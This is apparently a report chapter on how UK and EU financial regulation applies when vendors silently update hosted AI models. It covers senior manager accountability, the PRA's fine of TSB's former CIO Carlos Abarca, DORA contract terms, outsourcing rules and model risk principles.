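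According to Albu, firms must also be able to show that they understand how much autonomy their systems have, what risks they create, and which controls would manage those risks in real time and under stress. A supplier's update can make a firm's account of any of these wrong. Suppose an agent could only draft repayment plans until an update gave it a tool to set up the payments. The manager's file would still describe an agent that only drafts plans. A real-time control would have to stop the first unexpected payment, which a quarterly review could not do.

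The lender could limit the damage by controlling the agent's permissions in its own systems. If its payment system rejects every instruction from the agent, the agent can't make payments through that system even if the supplier adds a payment tool. *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (O'Hanlon, 2026) reported the FCA's view that agents need clear limits to protect consumers. A limit that the supplier can't change is much safer than one written in the supplier's system prompt.

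According to Albu, the FCA also said that some agentic products may need authorisation at launch, while others may evolve in ways that bring them within regulation later. The FCA will keep assessing these services, including how they change over time. For example, a budgeting app might give general information. If an update from its AI supplier adds a feature that introduces users to lenders, the app's owner may have started credit broking without permission, even if the model works perfectly.

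According to Albu's summary of the statement, firms must consider the operational resilience of their commercial partners as well as their own. This requirement gives a manager a reason to ask a vendor about its update process, but does not define an adequate answer. The summary mentions no notice period for supplier changes and no interval for repeating tests.

### Whether the existing rules are enough

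The FCA says it does not plan "extra regulations for AI" and will rely on existing frameworks, including the senior managers regime. It argues that principles, unlike detailed rules, leave firms room to adapt as technology changes. In a separate note, Addleshaw Goddard says the regulators agree with one another on this but acknowledge that firms need more clarity about how the rules work in practice.

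A good argument for this approach is that an obligation to take reasonable steps can require more of a bank whose tool approves hundreds of loans an hour than of a firm whose tool sorts incoming post. The obligation also needs no amendment when suppliers start to update their models daily. If the FCA instead required a new test every 30 days, the interval would be too short for the post-sorting tool and far too long for the loan tool, and firms might do the monthly test and nothing else.

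The critics mostly accept the principles but complain that they are too vague to use. Brusnahan reports in *CFA Institute calls for greater clarity from FCA's AI approach* that the institute, a professional body for investment managers, supported the existing framework but wanted clearer definitions of "reasonable steps" and "meaningful oversight" for important retail uses. The industry group TheCityUK wanted targeted clarity on complex supply chains that involve unregulated technology companies. Some of its members saw value in non-binding worked examples, while others wanted the FCA to clarify only well-defined problems backed by evidence.

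A worked example about silent updates ought to satisfy both groups. The problem is specific, suppliers have documented it, and the example would be short. The FCA could describe a firm whose vendor changes a model without notice, and explain which checks it would have expected the firm to make before, during and after the change. It could write one version for a large bank and another for a small lender.

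#### How far past cases help

Addleshaw Goddard takes a middle position, arguing that existing guidance and past enforcement provide "part of the answer". It infers from cases about older IT systems that managers should consider carefully what a tool is for, understand its key dependencies, assess how their firm tested and approved it, and evaluate how well it works in practice. It regards management information and ongoing monitoring as essential, as they were for older technology.

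These cases are useful for the work a manager does before approving a change, but less so for a silent update. In a traditional IT migration, senior people meet to decide whether to go ahead, and an investigator can later examine what they asked. When a supplier changes a hosted model without notice, nobody at the firm holds such a meeting. The cases suggest what a manager should ask once a change is known, but don't establish how hard the manager should look for unannounced changes.

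The law firm Addleshaw Goddard sees another gap, because new tools increasingly make decisions themselves. It describes a manager who introduces an AI tool after a successful pilot, having been advised that it may sometimes behave unexpectedly. The tool cuts the average wait from a month to two days. Customers get the same outcome as before in 95% of cases, but in the other 5% the tool fails badly. The firm believes there are strong arguments that the manager is not personally culpable, but considers the matter arguable under the current regime.

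Suppose a silent update raises the failure rate from 5% to 8%. The manager had considered and accepted 5%, but nobody at the firm agreed to the higher rate, so the original advice and the successful pilot are no longer much of a defence. To have an 80% chance of detecting the rise, the firm would need just over 1,050 test cases in each run. This is reasonable for a bank that decides thousands of cases a week but impossible for a small firm with 300 customers, whose manager would have to rely on staff reading individual decisions or not let the tool decide alone.

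The example also shows why the manager should act on the 5%. Serious harm to one customer in twenty is a problem even if the supplier never changes the model, and a manager who knows about it has to deal with it. The benefits to the other 95% may explain the decision to launch the tool, but they can hardly justify leaving the failures unfixed.

#### What the October paper left open

David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, was more critical of the October examples, saying that they shine "little light on regulatory expectations" (Rundle, 2026). His article's headline refers to an "accountability gap" for senior management. Latham & Watkins was more positive and treated the paper containing the examples as a benchmark for firms.

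A list of good and poor practices helps a compliance team find obvious weaknesses, such as a tool that nobody owns. Rundle's criticism is stronger when a manager must decide whether to test a complaints tool every night or every month, because the manager needs to know how much testing is enough. The Treasury Committee had asked specifically about the level of assurance. Until the FCA answers with a concrete example or brings a case, a manager's best protection is to record why the chosen level seemed sensible for that tool and firm.

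Reform of the regime is unlikely to fill this gap. In July 2025 the Treasury consulted on reducing the regime's requirements, mainly by removing the certification of less senior staff from the statute and requiring regulators' advance approval for fewer appointments. Neither change would alter the reasonable steps test or deal with suppliers.

### Australia's list of reasonable steps

Australia's Financial Accountability Regime Act 2023 includes a short explanation of reasonable steps. The Act has applied to banks since March 2024 and to insurers and pension trustees since March 2025. It makes senior executives and directors "accountable persons", who must take reasonable steps to prevent matters that would harm the firm's financial soundness or cause a material breach of certain financial laws.

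Under the Act, reasonable steps include appropriate governance, control and risk management. They also include safeguards against inappropriate delegation, and appropriate procedures for identifying and fixing problems that arise or may arise.

| | UK duty of responsibility | UK conduct rules | Australian regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the firm have broken a rule? | Yes | No | No |
| Where is "reasonable steps" explained? | Regulators' guidance | Regulators' guidance | The Act, with regulators' guidance |
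| Main consequences for the manager | Fine, censure, suspension or ban | Fine, censure, suspension or ban | Disqualification and loss of bonus pay |

The words "may arise" are useful for silent updates. Because such updates are a known problem, an Australian bank that runs a hosted model and has no procedure for detecting them would struggle to claim that it had taken reasonable steps. A UK regulator could reach the same conclusion from the FCA's factors on monitoring and risk management, but would have to combine several entries from a longer list.

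The Australian duty is also narrower because a few defective complaint letters might not amount to a material breach, whereas in the UK any breach of a regulatory requirement can engage the duty of responsibility. The FCA would be unlikely to pursue a senior manager over three defective letters, but the UK statute has no materiality threshold for the manager to rely on.

The UK could copy the Australian list fairly easily. Doing so would give managers a shorter text and give the basic elements the authority of Parliament, which the FCA's guidance lacks. It would not settle the hardest question about a supplier's changes, because each item on the list depends on the word "appropriate" or "inappropriate". An Australian executive with a hosted complaints tool still has to decide whether an appropriate procedure means testing the tool every night or every quarter.

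## The TSB migration: a manager fined over a supplier

On 13 April 2023 the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of TSB Bank, for how he had overseen a technology supplier. The case is the closest UK example of a regulator explaining what reasonable steps mean for a manager who depends on another company's systems, though it did not involve AI. According to *PRA takes the UK's first enforcement action*, a commentary by the law firm Linklaters, it was also the first action against anyone for breaking the Senior Manager Conduct Rules.

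### The move to a new platform

The PRA's *Final Notice* (2023) recounts that TSB separated from Lloyds Banking Group in June 2014 but kept using Lloyds' computer systems. The Spanish bank Sabadell bid for TSB in March 2015, expecting to save money by moving it to Sabadell's own platform, Proteo. That December TSB decided to move to a new UK version of Proteo. It hired two Sabadell subsidiaries, together known as SABIS, to design, build, test and then run the platform. Abarca had been chief executive of the Spanish subsidiary until he joined TSB in October 2015. At TSB he was responsible for the migration and for the bank's relationship with SABIS.

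SABIS depended on other companies for much of the work. The contracts listed 85 subcontractors, which the PRA calls "fourth parties" because SABIS was the third party. TSB had no contract with any of them. Eleven of the subcontractors supplied critical or important functions, and SABIS regarded four of those as critical to the migration. Global Relay's *Fine for former CIO at TSB breathes new life* repeats a finding that SABIS had "no experience" of managing services from a large number of UK subcontractors.

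TSB planned to migrate on 5 November 2017, but the work ran late and Abarca was instrumental in the decision to postpone. By then the bank had moved a few services ahead of the main migration, including its mobile app, cash machines and faster payments, and each had problems. In October 2017 Abarca and other executives reported that some of the incidents came from defects that testing had missed, and that recovery had been too slow. In a report to the board that month, the chief risk officer raised a concern that TSB still could not understand the risks in SABIS's whole service, including those from subcontractors.

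| Date (2018) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 4–5 April | SABIS asks its four critical subcontractors to confirm that they are ready, and three reply |
| 5 April | SABIS writes to Abarca that it is confident, though some tests are unfinished |
| 10 April | The last subcontractor replies, on the day the board meets to decide whether to give up its fallback option with Lloyds |
| 12 April | TSB serves notice on Lloyds, which commits it to the migration |
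| 17 April | The remaining tests finish, and Abarca signs a statement that SABIS is prepared |
| 18 April | The board considers a 972-page memorandum that recommends going ahead |
| 20–22 April | TSB migrates |

The data moved across successfully, but the platform began to fail almost immediately. Customers had trouble with online, mobile and telephone banking and with card payments, and the failures reached all 550 branches. The PRA counted 1.9 million affected customers. Returning to the Lloyds platform after the migration was "essentially impossible". It took TSB until December 2018 to get back to normal, and it paid £32.7 million in redress, according to the PRA.

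### What the PRA found

Abarca broke Senior Manager Conduct Rule 2 by failing to take reasonable steps to ensure that TSB complied with the PRA's outsourcing rules. The PRA made five main criticisms, which overlap. The numbers refer to paragraphs of the notice and its annexes.

1. Abarca did not ensure that he or his team got enough assurance that SABIS was ready, or that it was managing its critical subcontractors properly (3.2; Annex B, 3.4(b)). The letter and the subcontractors' confirmations were partly "forward looking statements of good intention or expectation", and all but one mentioned unfinished tasks or tests (2.20; Annex A, 5.14).
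2. He did not check whether SABIS had critically assessed what its subcontractors told it (2.20). SABIS was still developing its system for managing suppliers in February 2018, yet he did not appear to have considered whether he needed more information (Annex A, 5.6–5.7).
3. He relied too heavily on SABIS's letter. He knew that some tests were unfinished when SABIS wrote it, but he did not ask for an updated version before the board decided (3.3; Annex A, 5.14; Annex B, 3.3). It was also not enough that the subcontractors' contracts complied with the outsourcing rules (3.3).
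4. He gave the board a single paragraph on SABIS, in which he was "satisfied that this confirmation can be relied upon". He did not attach the letter, and the board's papers did not include it (3.3; Annex A, 5.15–5.16).
5. He did not ensure that TSB formally reassessed SABIS as the programme went on, even after the problems with the early services (2.18, 3.4; Annex A, 5.8–5.10; Annex B, 3.4(a)).

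The third criticism is narrower than it looks. The outstanding tests finished on 17 April, the day Abarca signed his statement, so he might have been able to get a letter confirming that the work was complete. The letter he had was twelve days old and only predicted that the work would be completed.

The PRA attributed the technical failures mainly to problems with configuration, capacity and coding. It concluded that Abarca's failings contributed significantly to the disruption, but it did not identify a question he could have asked that would have exposed those problems. On the PRA's approach, a manager can apparently be at fault for weak checks even if nobody proves that better ones would have worked. This matters when an AI supplier changes its model without notice, because a firm can rarely show afterwards which test would have caught the change.

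The test was whether his conduct fell "outside the range of reasonable responses" for someone in his position (4.5). As Linklaters points out, this means more than one response can be reasonable. Two managers could choose different testing schedules for the same AI tool and both comply.

The PRA set the fine at 15% of Abarca's annual income of about £777,000, which came to £116,600. A 30% discount for settling early reduced it to £81,620. The PRA did not find that he had been dishonest or had broken the rules deliberately or recklessly. His cooperation and clean record did not reduce the fine further. At the same rate, a director who earned £90,000 would face a fine of £13,500 before any discount.

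TSB itself had received much larger fines in December 2022, £29.75 million from the FCA and £18.9 million from the PRA. The total of £48.65 million would have been £69.5 million without the settlement discount, according to the PRA. The PRA based its *Final Notice* (2022) to the bank on two of its Fundamental Rules, one on skill and care and one on how a firm organises and controls its affairs.

### The same findings after a silent update

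Each criticism of Abarca has a rough equivalent for a manager whose tool for handling complaints or lending runs on a hosted model. This is an inference, since the PRA has not applied the decision to AI.

| At TSB | With a hosted AI model | Does the finding carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting a prediction as assurance | Filing a vendor's statement that updates have only minor effects, with no test results | Yes |
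| Not asking how SABIS checked its subcontractors | Not asking how the vendor finds out about changes by the host or the developer | Yes for the vendor, much less for the developer |
| Not updating an old confirmation | Relying on March's test results for a model that changed in May | Only if the manager knew or should have known that the results might be out of date |
| Giving the board a conclusion without the evidence | Reporting that a tool "has been tested", with no date or version | Yes |
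| Not reassessing the supplier after early faults | Leaving a tool's approval unchanged after a bad update | Yes |

The first row matters most in practice, since most firms in the Bank of England's survey rely on vendors' assurances. These assurances can be sincere but wrong. OpenAI underestimated its GPT-4o update of April 2025, so a letter of comfort written that week would have been no more use to a lender than SABIS's letter was to TSB. Linklaters draws the lesson from the case that a manager might "trust" but should also "verify". For an AI tool, verifying means running some of the firm's own cases through it.

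The subcontractor finding fits the AI supply chain well, because a lender can often see its vendor but not the host or the developer, just as TSB could see SABIS but not the companies behind it. The PRA said that a firm relying on a supplier to manage others must oversee that supplier in a "sufficiently engaged and proactive" way (4.2). A lender could reasonably ask its vendor who reads the developer's changelog, how soon they pass on what they find and what they test first. If the vendor can't answer, the lender still knows nothing about the developer's plans, but it has learned that the vendor may not be monitoring the developer's changes adequately.

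Reassessment carries over best to AI suppliers because it does not depend on advance notice. At TSB, trouble with cash machines and the mobile app should have prompted the bank to reconsider whether SABIS could deliver everything else. Suppose an unannounced model change in May removes the paragraph about the ombudsman from a lender's complaint letters, and the vendor fixes the fault in three weeks. In September the sales team proposes using the same tool to decide small refunds. By the same logic, the lender's director should first find out whether the vendor would notice another unannounced change. Confirming that the missing paragraph is back does not address what the fault revealed about the vendor.

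The finding about the board could also easily recur, for example if a manager wrote that "the vendor has confirmed that the model is stable". The board would learn more from a short note that the firm tested 585 past complaints on 3 May, that the vendor does not promise to report routing changes, and that staff now read 20 letters a week. Linklaters advises managers to attach the confirmations that their own assurance relies on. Directors could then see, for example, that a vendor's letter covers only the model's weights or is eleven months old.

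### Where the comparison is weak

TSB chose when to migrate and had already postponed once. Most of the findings about the letter depend on somebody having to decide, on a particular day, whether to go ahead. When a supplier updates a model without notice, the firm has no such decision to make, and a manager cannot know to ask for an updated letter beforehand. The case is therefore a poor guide to how often a firm should check for unannounced changes.

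The PRA's expectations also apply outside planned projects. In its guidance on individual accountability, the PRA gives the example that a manager might be accountable when a failure to monitor a third party's services under an outsourcing agreement leads to a breach of the outsourcing rules (Annex B, 2.7). That could happen without a migration. The PRA also wrote that a firm's actual oversight must "live up to the intent of the contract" (Annex B, 2.5). A lender that negotiates a right to be told about changes and then never reads the notices would not meet that standard.

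The case is an imperfect guide to AI suppliers because SABIS was an affiliate of TSB. A manager might have more reason to trust a sister company, particularly one he used to run, but the PRA applied its outsourcing rules to SABIS as it would have to an outside supplier (4.2). A firm with no such connection to OpenAI or Anthropic can hardly claim a better reason to rely on their assurances.

On the other hand, Abarca could get answers. He chaired the committee that oversaw delivery of the migration, and SABIS collected confirmations from three of its four critical subcontractors within about a day. A credit union with little bargaining power is unlikely to get a signed statement from a large AI company about next month's routing. It would be unfair to criticise its manager for not having a document that the supplier gives to nobody. The manager would still need to explain why the firm did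 not run its own test cases or have staff check the letters to customers, since neither needs the supplier's permission.

A mistake with a complaints tool is also usually easier to reverse. Once TSB had moved to the new platform, it could not easily go back, so almost everything depended on checks made beforehand. A lender can usually switch off a complaints tool within hours and have staff write the letters. For such a tool, detecting faults quickly and having someone with authority to stop it may do more good than many written assurances. That changes if the tool makes payments, or if the firm no longer has enough staff to do the work by hand.

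TSB's size also mattered. It had 5.2 million customers, and the PRA expected steps in keeping with a complex, large-scale IT programme (4.6). The PRA had also warned TSB, including Abarca, that a growing bank might be more vulnerable to disruption than better-established rivals. A manager at a small lender who uses AI to sort incoming post has had no such warning and runs a much smaller risk. Most faults in complaint letters would also interest the FCA more than the PRA.

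#### A settled case

No tribunal tested the PRA's reasoning, because Abarca settled. Settling saved him £34,980 and the cost and uncertainty of a hearing. Linklaters' *PRA Hambro Wyelands fine*, about a later PRA case, suggests that regulators may also prefer settling on grounds of negligence to risking a long fight over alleged deliberate conduct in the Upper Tribunal, the court that hears challenges to their decisions. A settled notice shows how the regulator thinks, but it does not bind a tribunal.

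Abarca could have raised serious arguments at a hearing. TSB's risk oversight and internal audit teams had each given the board an opinion on the migration, and outside consultants had written more than 40 reports. The PRA described these checks but did not discuss whether they made it more reasonable for him to rely on SABIS's letter. A tribunal might have asked how much one manager must verify personally when several other teams are also checking. The same question would arise at a bank where the technology, risk and complaints teams all check an AI tool.

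The case also did not settle how managers share responsibility. Abarca split the outsourcing duties with another senior manager, but Linklaters notes that this played no part in the findings. The decision therefore does not help to divide the blame between, for example, an operations chief who receives a supplier's notice and a complaints director who is responsible for the letters.

### Later decisions against senior managers

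Linklaters expected the Abarca fine to be the first of an "imminent series" that would further clarify reasonable steps. Published decisions and enforcement lists up to early December 2026 show no later case of a UK regulator penalising a senior manager over a supplier or a change of technology.

In the closest later case, the PRA acted against Hunter, the former chief executive of Wyelands Bank, over transactions that exceeded limits on lending to connected parties. Linklaters' *New SMCR fine* reports that he breached the same conduct rule as Abarca, as well as the rule on effective control. A&O Shearman's *Former Chief Executive of bank fined for failing to take "reasonable steps"* counted this as only the second action on reasonable steps under the Senior Manager Conduct Rules. The bank had failed to identify that its borrowers were connected, so the problem was its understanding of its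 own transactions rather than a supplier's work. In April 2025 the PRA also fined Hambro, a former non-executive director of Wyelands, £72,000 for a lack of skill and care, according to A&O Shearman's *PRA fines former notified non-executive director of Wyelands Bank* (2025).

Several other cases were about honesty with the regulator. The FCA fined Kristo Käärmann, chief executive of the payments company Wise, £350,000 for not telling it about his tax problems (CMS, 2024). In 2025 the Upper Tribunal upheld a fine and ban for James Staley, former chief executive of Barclays, over a misleading letter to the FCA, according to Stephenson Harwood's *FCA Decision Notice in the case of Carlos Ricardo Fuenmayor*. Fuenmayor, who ran BancTrust, is challenging a £99,600 fine for failing to disclose foreign investigations and sanctions.

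Fines in 2026 have followed a similar pattern. The FCA (2026) listed 14 by 25 August, 12 of them against individuals. The reasons it gave include insider dealing, misleading company information and a lack of integrity, but no supplier or technology failure. The latest entry in the FCA's *2026 fines* (2026), dated 30 September, is another integrity case. The PRA fined three companies, the Bank of London and its parent in March and the insurer HDI Global in July, over misleading capital information and inaccurate reporting. Regulation Tomorrow's *Enforcement & Investigations*, a law blog whose entries run to 30 November, lists no action over a manager's oversight of a supplier.

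However, BCLP's *SM&CR 2.0* describes the FCA's pipeline of live investigations into senior managers as substantial, and a case about an event in 2026 might not end for years. There is also new guidance on the rule that Abarca broke. According to Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026), a manager may breach the rule by failing to take reasonable steps to ensure that the firm tells the FCA what it must. A director who discovers that an unannounced update has spoiled 3,000 letters therefore has to consider whether the firm should report the problem, as well as how to fix the tool.

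Supervisors are still finding the weakness that led to Abarca's fine. Simmons & Simmons report that the FCA reviewed sanctions compliance at more than 150 firms and found that some relied heavily on group arrangements or outside vendors with limited local oversight. Several firms could not show that they had effectively overseen or validated the controls they depended on. A bank that never tests the payment-screening software it buys is in much the same position as a lender that never tests its complaints tool, even if neither supplier has changed anything yet.

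## Outsourcing and model risk rules in finance

A bank that rents a language model to assess loans or answer complaints usually has to follow two sets of rules. Outsourcing and resilience rules cover what the contract must contain, what the supplier has to report and how the bank would manage without the supplier. Model risk rules cover how the bank tests the model, who approves it and when it is checked again. Different departments often handle the two, so after an unannounced change the procurement team will want to know whether the supplier broke the contract, and the validation team will want to know whether its last approval still holds.

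Supervisors wrote most of these rules before banks began to use hosted language models. The older texts don't mention silent updates, so a firm has to work out what they require from duties designed for software changes, cloud storage and credit scores.

### The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers, investment firms and most other financial companies in the European Union since 17 January 2025. It also affects UK banks that have EU subsidiaries. The Act covers "ICT services", which are digital and data services that a provider supplies through computer systems on an ongoing basis. A hosted model fits this definition, and so does a vendor's complaints tool built on one. An open-weight model that a bank downloads once and runs itself probably doesn't, because nobody is providing an ongoing service, though a support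 contract for the model might.

Article 9 requires a firm to have documented procedures for recording, testing, assessing and approving each change to its systems, and then checking the result. This is straightforward for software the firm controls, but when a supplier changes a hosted model without notice, the firm can't test or approve the change beforehand.

The Act doesn't settle whether the duty covers changes the bank didn't make itself. A bank could argue that it doesn't. A supervisor might reply that the model is part of the bank's lending system, and that the bank chose an arrangement that lets somebody else alter it. A bank that pins a snapshot and treats each move to a new one as a change needing approval is in a much better position than one that calls an alias.

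#### What the contract must contain

Article 30 sets minimum terms for every ICT contract and adds more when the service supports a "critical or important" function.

| Subject | Every ICT contract | Added for critical or important functions |
|---|---|---|
| Service levels | A description of the agreed levels | Precise quantitative and qualitative targets |
| Notice | Advance notice if the service or data will move to another location | Notice of any development that might materially affect the provider's ability to meet the agreed levels |
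| Audit | Cooperation with the firm's supervisors | Rights of access, inspection and audit |
| Exit | Termination rights and minimum notice periods | An exit strategy with an adequate transition period |

Whether the notice term covers a silent update depends on the agreed service levels. Suppose a lender's contract promises only that the model will be available 99.9% of the time. An update makes the model leave the ombudsman paragraph out of complaint letters, but the model still answers every request. The provider has met its availability target, so it can say that the update did not affect its ability to do so.

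The lender can fix this by adding a quality target. The contract might require that no more than 2% of replies to an agreed set of 585 past complaints lack a required element, which allows 11 faulty replies. If an update raises the error rate to 5%, the test should produce about 29. A vendor that runs the test before releasing the update will then know it has something to report. The developer of the underlying model won't test every release on one lender's complaints, so this term works best with the vendor, which can test its own tool whenever it learns of a change further up the supply chain.

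Article 28 also requires the firm's contracts to let it leave if its monitoring reveals circumstances that could alter how the service performs, including material changes to the arrangement. The firm's own test results can therefore justify leaving, whereas the email clause in OpenAI's 2025 agreement applied only if OpenAI decided that functionality had fallen.

Under technical standards that took effect in 2025, a provider supporting critical or important functions must warn the firm of material changes to its subcontracting in time for the firm to object. If a vendor replaces one company's model with another's, that could well count as a material change. An upgrade from the same developer probably wouldn't, even if it changed the letters just as much.

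DORA places most of these duties on the financial firm. A bank that signs a contract without a required term breaches the Act, even if the AI supplier refused to include it. The exceptions are suppliers that EU supervisors have designated as critical and now oversee directly. National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector* reports that the supervisors named 19 companies, including IBM, Bloomberg and Tata Consultancy Services. This first list, published in November 2025, included no specialist AI developer.

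#### When a function is critical or important

Under DORA, a function is critical or important if disrupting it would materially harm the firm's finances or the soundness or continuity of its services. It also qualifies if its "defective" performance would materially impair the firm's compliance with financial services law. A model that stays online but gives wrong answers can therefore matter as much as one that stops working.

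A tool that decides most of a bank's mortgage applications would almost certainly support such a function, while one that sorts incoming post for staff would not. A tool that writes complaint letters might or might not, depending on how many it writes and whether staff read them. The answer can also change under the same contract. A bank may classify the tool as minor while staff are rewriting every draft, and never reassess it after they start sending most drafts unread.

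### The PRA's outsourcing statement, SS2/21

In the UK, the PRA's main text on suppliers is supervisory statement SS2/21, in force since March 2022. It applies to banks, building societies, insurers and the largest investment firms. A consumer lender that only the FCA regulates is subject to the FCA's outsourcing rules instead, which vary by type of firm.

Outsourcing means having somebody else perform a process, service or activity that the firm would otherwise carry out itself. A vendor's tool that drafts replies to complaints fits this definition well, while general access to a chatbot for staff looks more like buying software. Whether or not an arrangement counts as outsourcing, the PRA expects firms to assess its risk and, if it is material, to control it properly.

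An outsourcing arrangement is "material" if its weakness or failure would cast serious doubt on whether the firm still met the basic conditions of its authorisation or the PRA's Fundamental Rules. A bank must notify the PRA before it enters into a material arrangement or significantly changes one. The PRA expects the contract to contain terms much like those in DORA, including measurable service levels, audit rights and notice of developments that may affect the provider's performance.

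The PRA's version of the notice term also refers to performing the service in compliance with the law. This gives a UK bank a slightly better argument when an update removes legally required wording from its letters but the service still meets every agreed service level. The provider could still reply that the law binds the bank, so a quality target is safer than the general words.

The PRA expects a firm to tell it if a provider in a material outsourcing can't or won't agree to terms the firm needs. A bank can't force a large AI company to promise notice of routing changes, but it can limit what the model does and tell the PRA about the missing term before something goes wrong.

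#### Exit plans and resilience tests

Material outsourcing also requires an exit plan that the firm has tested as far as possible. For a hosted model, naming another supplier isn't enough, because a system prompt that works well on one model may produce poor letters on another. The bank could run its 585 complaints through the alternative once a year and record how many replies fail. It should also check who developed the alternative. Moving from Azure to OpenAI's own API may help if Azure fails, but not if OpenAI retires the model on both.

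Separate resilience rules require banks, insurers and some other UK firms to identify their important business services, set a limit on how much disruption to each is tolerable, and test whether they could stay within that limit. The law firm Ropes & Gray recommends adding AI scenarios to these tests, such as a supplier outage, a model failure or the loss of an important AI tool. A bank should include at least one scenario in which the tool seems to work normally but has been sending bad letters for three weeks. This would test whether the bank could identify the affected customers.

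Ropes & Gray lists incident notification, auditability, subcontracting controls and exit planning among the contract terms to strengthen. Incident notification alone would miss many silent updates, because a supplier that believes a change is an improvement doesn't report it as an incident. A bank therefore needs a separate promise of notice before material changes.

### The UK's critical third parties regime

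Outsourcing rules work through each firm's contracts, so they do little about the risk created when hundreds of firms depend on the same supplier. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which monitors threats to the whole financial system, concluded in 2021 that growing reliance on a few cloud and other providers could increase risks to stability unless regulators had more direct oversight. HM Treasury's *Approach to Designating Critical Third Parties* (2024) explains that the government responded with new powers in the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023. The Treasury decides which companies to designate, and the Bank, the PRA and the FCA oversee them.

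The first designations under the UK's critical third parties regime took effect on 13 July 2026. They cover one company from each of the Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle groups, such as Microsoft Ireland Operations. Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the critical third parties regime* (2026) describes the designations as part of a rolling programme, with more expected.

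A designated company must follow six fundamental rules, which Pinsent Masons' *Cloud provider designations ‘bring UK critical third parties regime to life’* compares to the high-level principles that financial firms already follow. More detailed requirements apply to its "systemic" services, those whose failure could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. The company must assess, test and approve changes to these services before making them, and give the firms that use the services enough information to manage their own risks.

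This is the closest any of the UK regimes comes to regulating a supplier's updates directly, but it may not cover an AI model. Microsoft's designation doesn't automatically make Azure OpenAI a systemic service. Even if it were one, the requirements concern resilience, so Microsoft could test an update thoroughly, find that the service stayed secure and available, and still release a model that wrote worse complaint letters.

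#### Why customers keep their duties

The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) says the regime complements rather than replaces the existing outsourcing and resilience rules. Customers therefore keep all their own duties. Designation is different from authorisation, and designated companies may not present it as the regulators' endorsement.

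Both sets of duties are worth keeping because the regulators who oversee Microsoft are looking for failures that could spread through the financial system. A missing paragraph in one building society's letters isn't that kind of failure, and the regulators would have no reason to read the letters. Only the building society knows what its letters ought to say. A note in its approval file that the supplier "is overseen by the Bank of England" would be true of Microsoft Ireland but would not help the committee judge whether the tool works.

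The Treasury Committee wanted the major AI and cloud providers designated by the end of 2026. Breeden (2026), the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, replied in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* that an AI provider could be designated if the failure or disruption of its services would pose risks to financial stability. Designating OpenAI or Anthropic might improve the information their customers receive, and would let supervisors see directly how the companies test changes. A lender would still need to test its own cases.

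UK and EU authorities also signed a memorandum in January 2026 to coordinate their oversight, which aims to reduce the risks from cyberattacks and web outages, according to Insurance Journal's *UK Regulators Agree Deal to Coordinate With EU on Critical Third-Party Tech* (2026). The regimes were built for those events, which do not include a model becoming too agreeable without notice.

### How SS1/23 treats vendor models

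Another PRA supervisory statement, SS1/23, sets out model risk management principles. Since May 2024 it has applied to UK banks, building societies and large investment firms with permission to use their own models to calculate regulatory capital. Smaller banks can use parts of it, but it does not cover insurers or credit unions.

The PRA defines a model as a quantitative method that uses statistical, mathematical or similar techniques to turn inputs into outputs, which may be qualitative. A language model that turns a complaint into a letter can therefore count as a model. Breeden says the PRA's principles are technology-agnostic but deliberately include factors relevant to AI. A bank has to list its models in an inventory, rank them in tiers by importance and complexity, and have people independent of the developers validate them, with more work needed for models in the higher tiers.

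A bank that uses a vendor's model is expected to do three things:

1. Satisfy itself that the model has been validated to the standard the bank applies to its own models.
2. Verify that the vendor's data and assumptions are relevant to the bank's use.
3. Validate its own use of the model and monitor the model's performance against the bank's own outcomes.

A bank can usually do the first two with a conventional credit score. The vendor can explain which facts about a borrower the score uses, provide statistics on past defaults and say which country the borrowers came from. The developer of a large language model won't normally disclose its training data in enough detail for a bank to judge whether it suits British complaints. The bank may not even be able to match the supplier's published test results to the snapshot it is using, as Abraham and Bucknall found.

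In the 2026 UK survey, 54% of respondents named applying model risk management principles to vendors' models as a governance difficulty, according to Wraight. The third task is much more practical, because the bank can run old complaints through the tool and compare the tool's loan decisions with what borrowers later did. If the bank can't complete the first two tasks, it should record this in the model's file and give the tool less freedom.

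#### Recalibration and replacement

Banks have long distinguished between recalibrating a model and replacing it. Suppose a scoring model predicts that 4% of a group of borrowers will default, and 5% do. The bank can recalibrate the model by multiplying its predictions by 1.25, without changing anything else. The model still ranks borrowers in the same order, and a validator can check just the multiplier. If the bank builds a new model with different data, the validator has to validate it from scratch.

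A supplier's change to a language model doesn't fit neatly into either category. Further training alters billions of weights, but the model may write almost the same letters afterwards. If the supplier changes its routing instead, some customers' complaints go to a different model, even though no weights have changed. A bank told only that the service is now "more efficient" can't tell which of these has happened.

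It is most practical for a bank to base the amount of retesting on what it knows about the change and what the tool does. The bank should run the full regression test on a new snapshot before using it for loans or complaint letters. If the vendor edits one line of the system prompt, testing the critical cases and a smaller sample may be enough. When a probe suggests a change that the supplier won't explain, the bank should assume it has a different model until tests show that the results are still acceptable. SS1/23 doesn't prescribe these categories, but a bank could defend them as proportionate.

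Small changes also add up. Suppose a tool makes errors in 2% of letters when the bank approves it in January, and the bank repeats its full validation only if a new version's error rate is more than one percentage point higher than the last version's. Updates in March, June and September each add 0.8 points. None of them triggers a full validation, but by September the error rate is 4.4%, more than double the approved rate. If the bank instead compares each version with the January results, the June update triggers a full validation, when the error rate is 3.6%.

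#### Monitoring and revalidation

In SS1/23, the PRA expects banks to revalidate their models periodically, with the frequency depending on each model's tier. The validators decide whether the earlier findings are still valid and which tests to repeat. Between revalidations, the bank monitors performance against thresholds it set when it developed or approved the model. The PRA's list of suitable tests includes benchmarking and an analysis of overrides.

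For a hosted model, monitoring matters more than the date of the next review. If a bank validates its complaints tool every January, and a silent update on 1 March raises the error rate from 2% to 5%, the next review is ten months away. At 200 letters a working day, the bank would send about 42,000 letters by then, roughly 1,260 of them faulty because of the update. Although the bank would have kept to its review timetable, a supervisor would probably be more interested in why nobody checked the letters between reviews.

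The PRA is still working on how the principles apply to AI. According to Breeden, in October 2025 it discussed independent validation, explainability, ongoing monitoring and other topics with chief risk officers from some of the largest firms. In April 2026 she wrote that the Bank intended to build on the principles during the year, using good practice it had seen at firms. A particularly useful addition would be an example of how often a bank should retest a model that it can't pin to one version.

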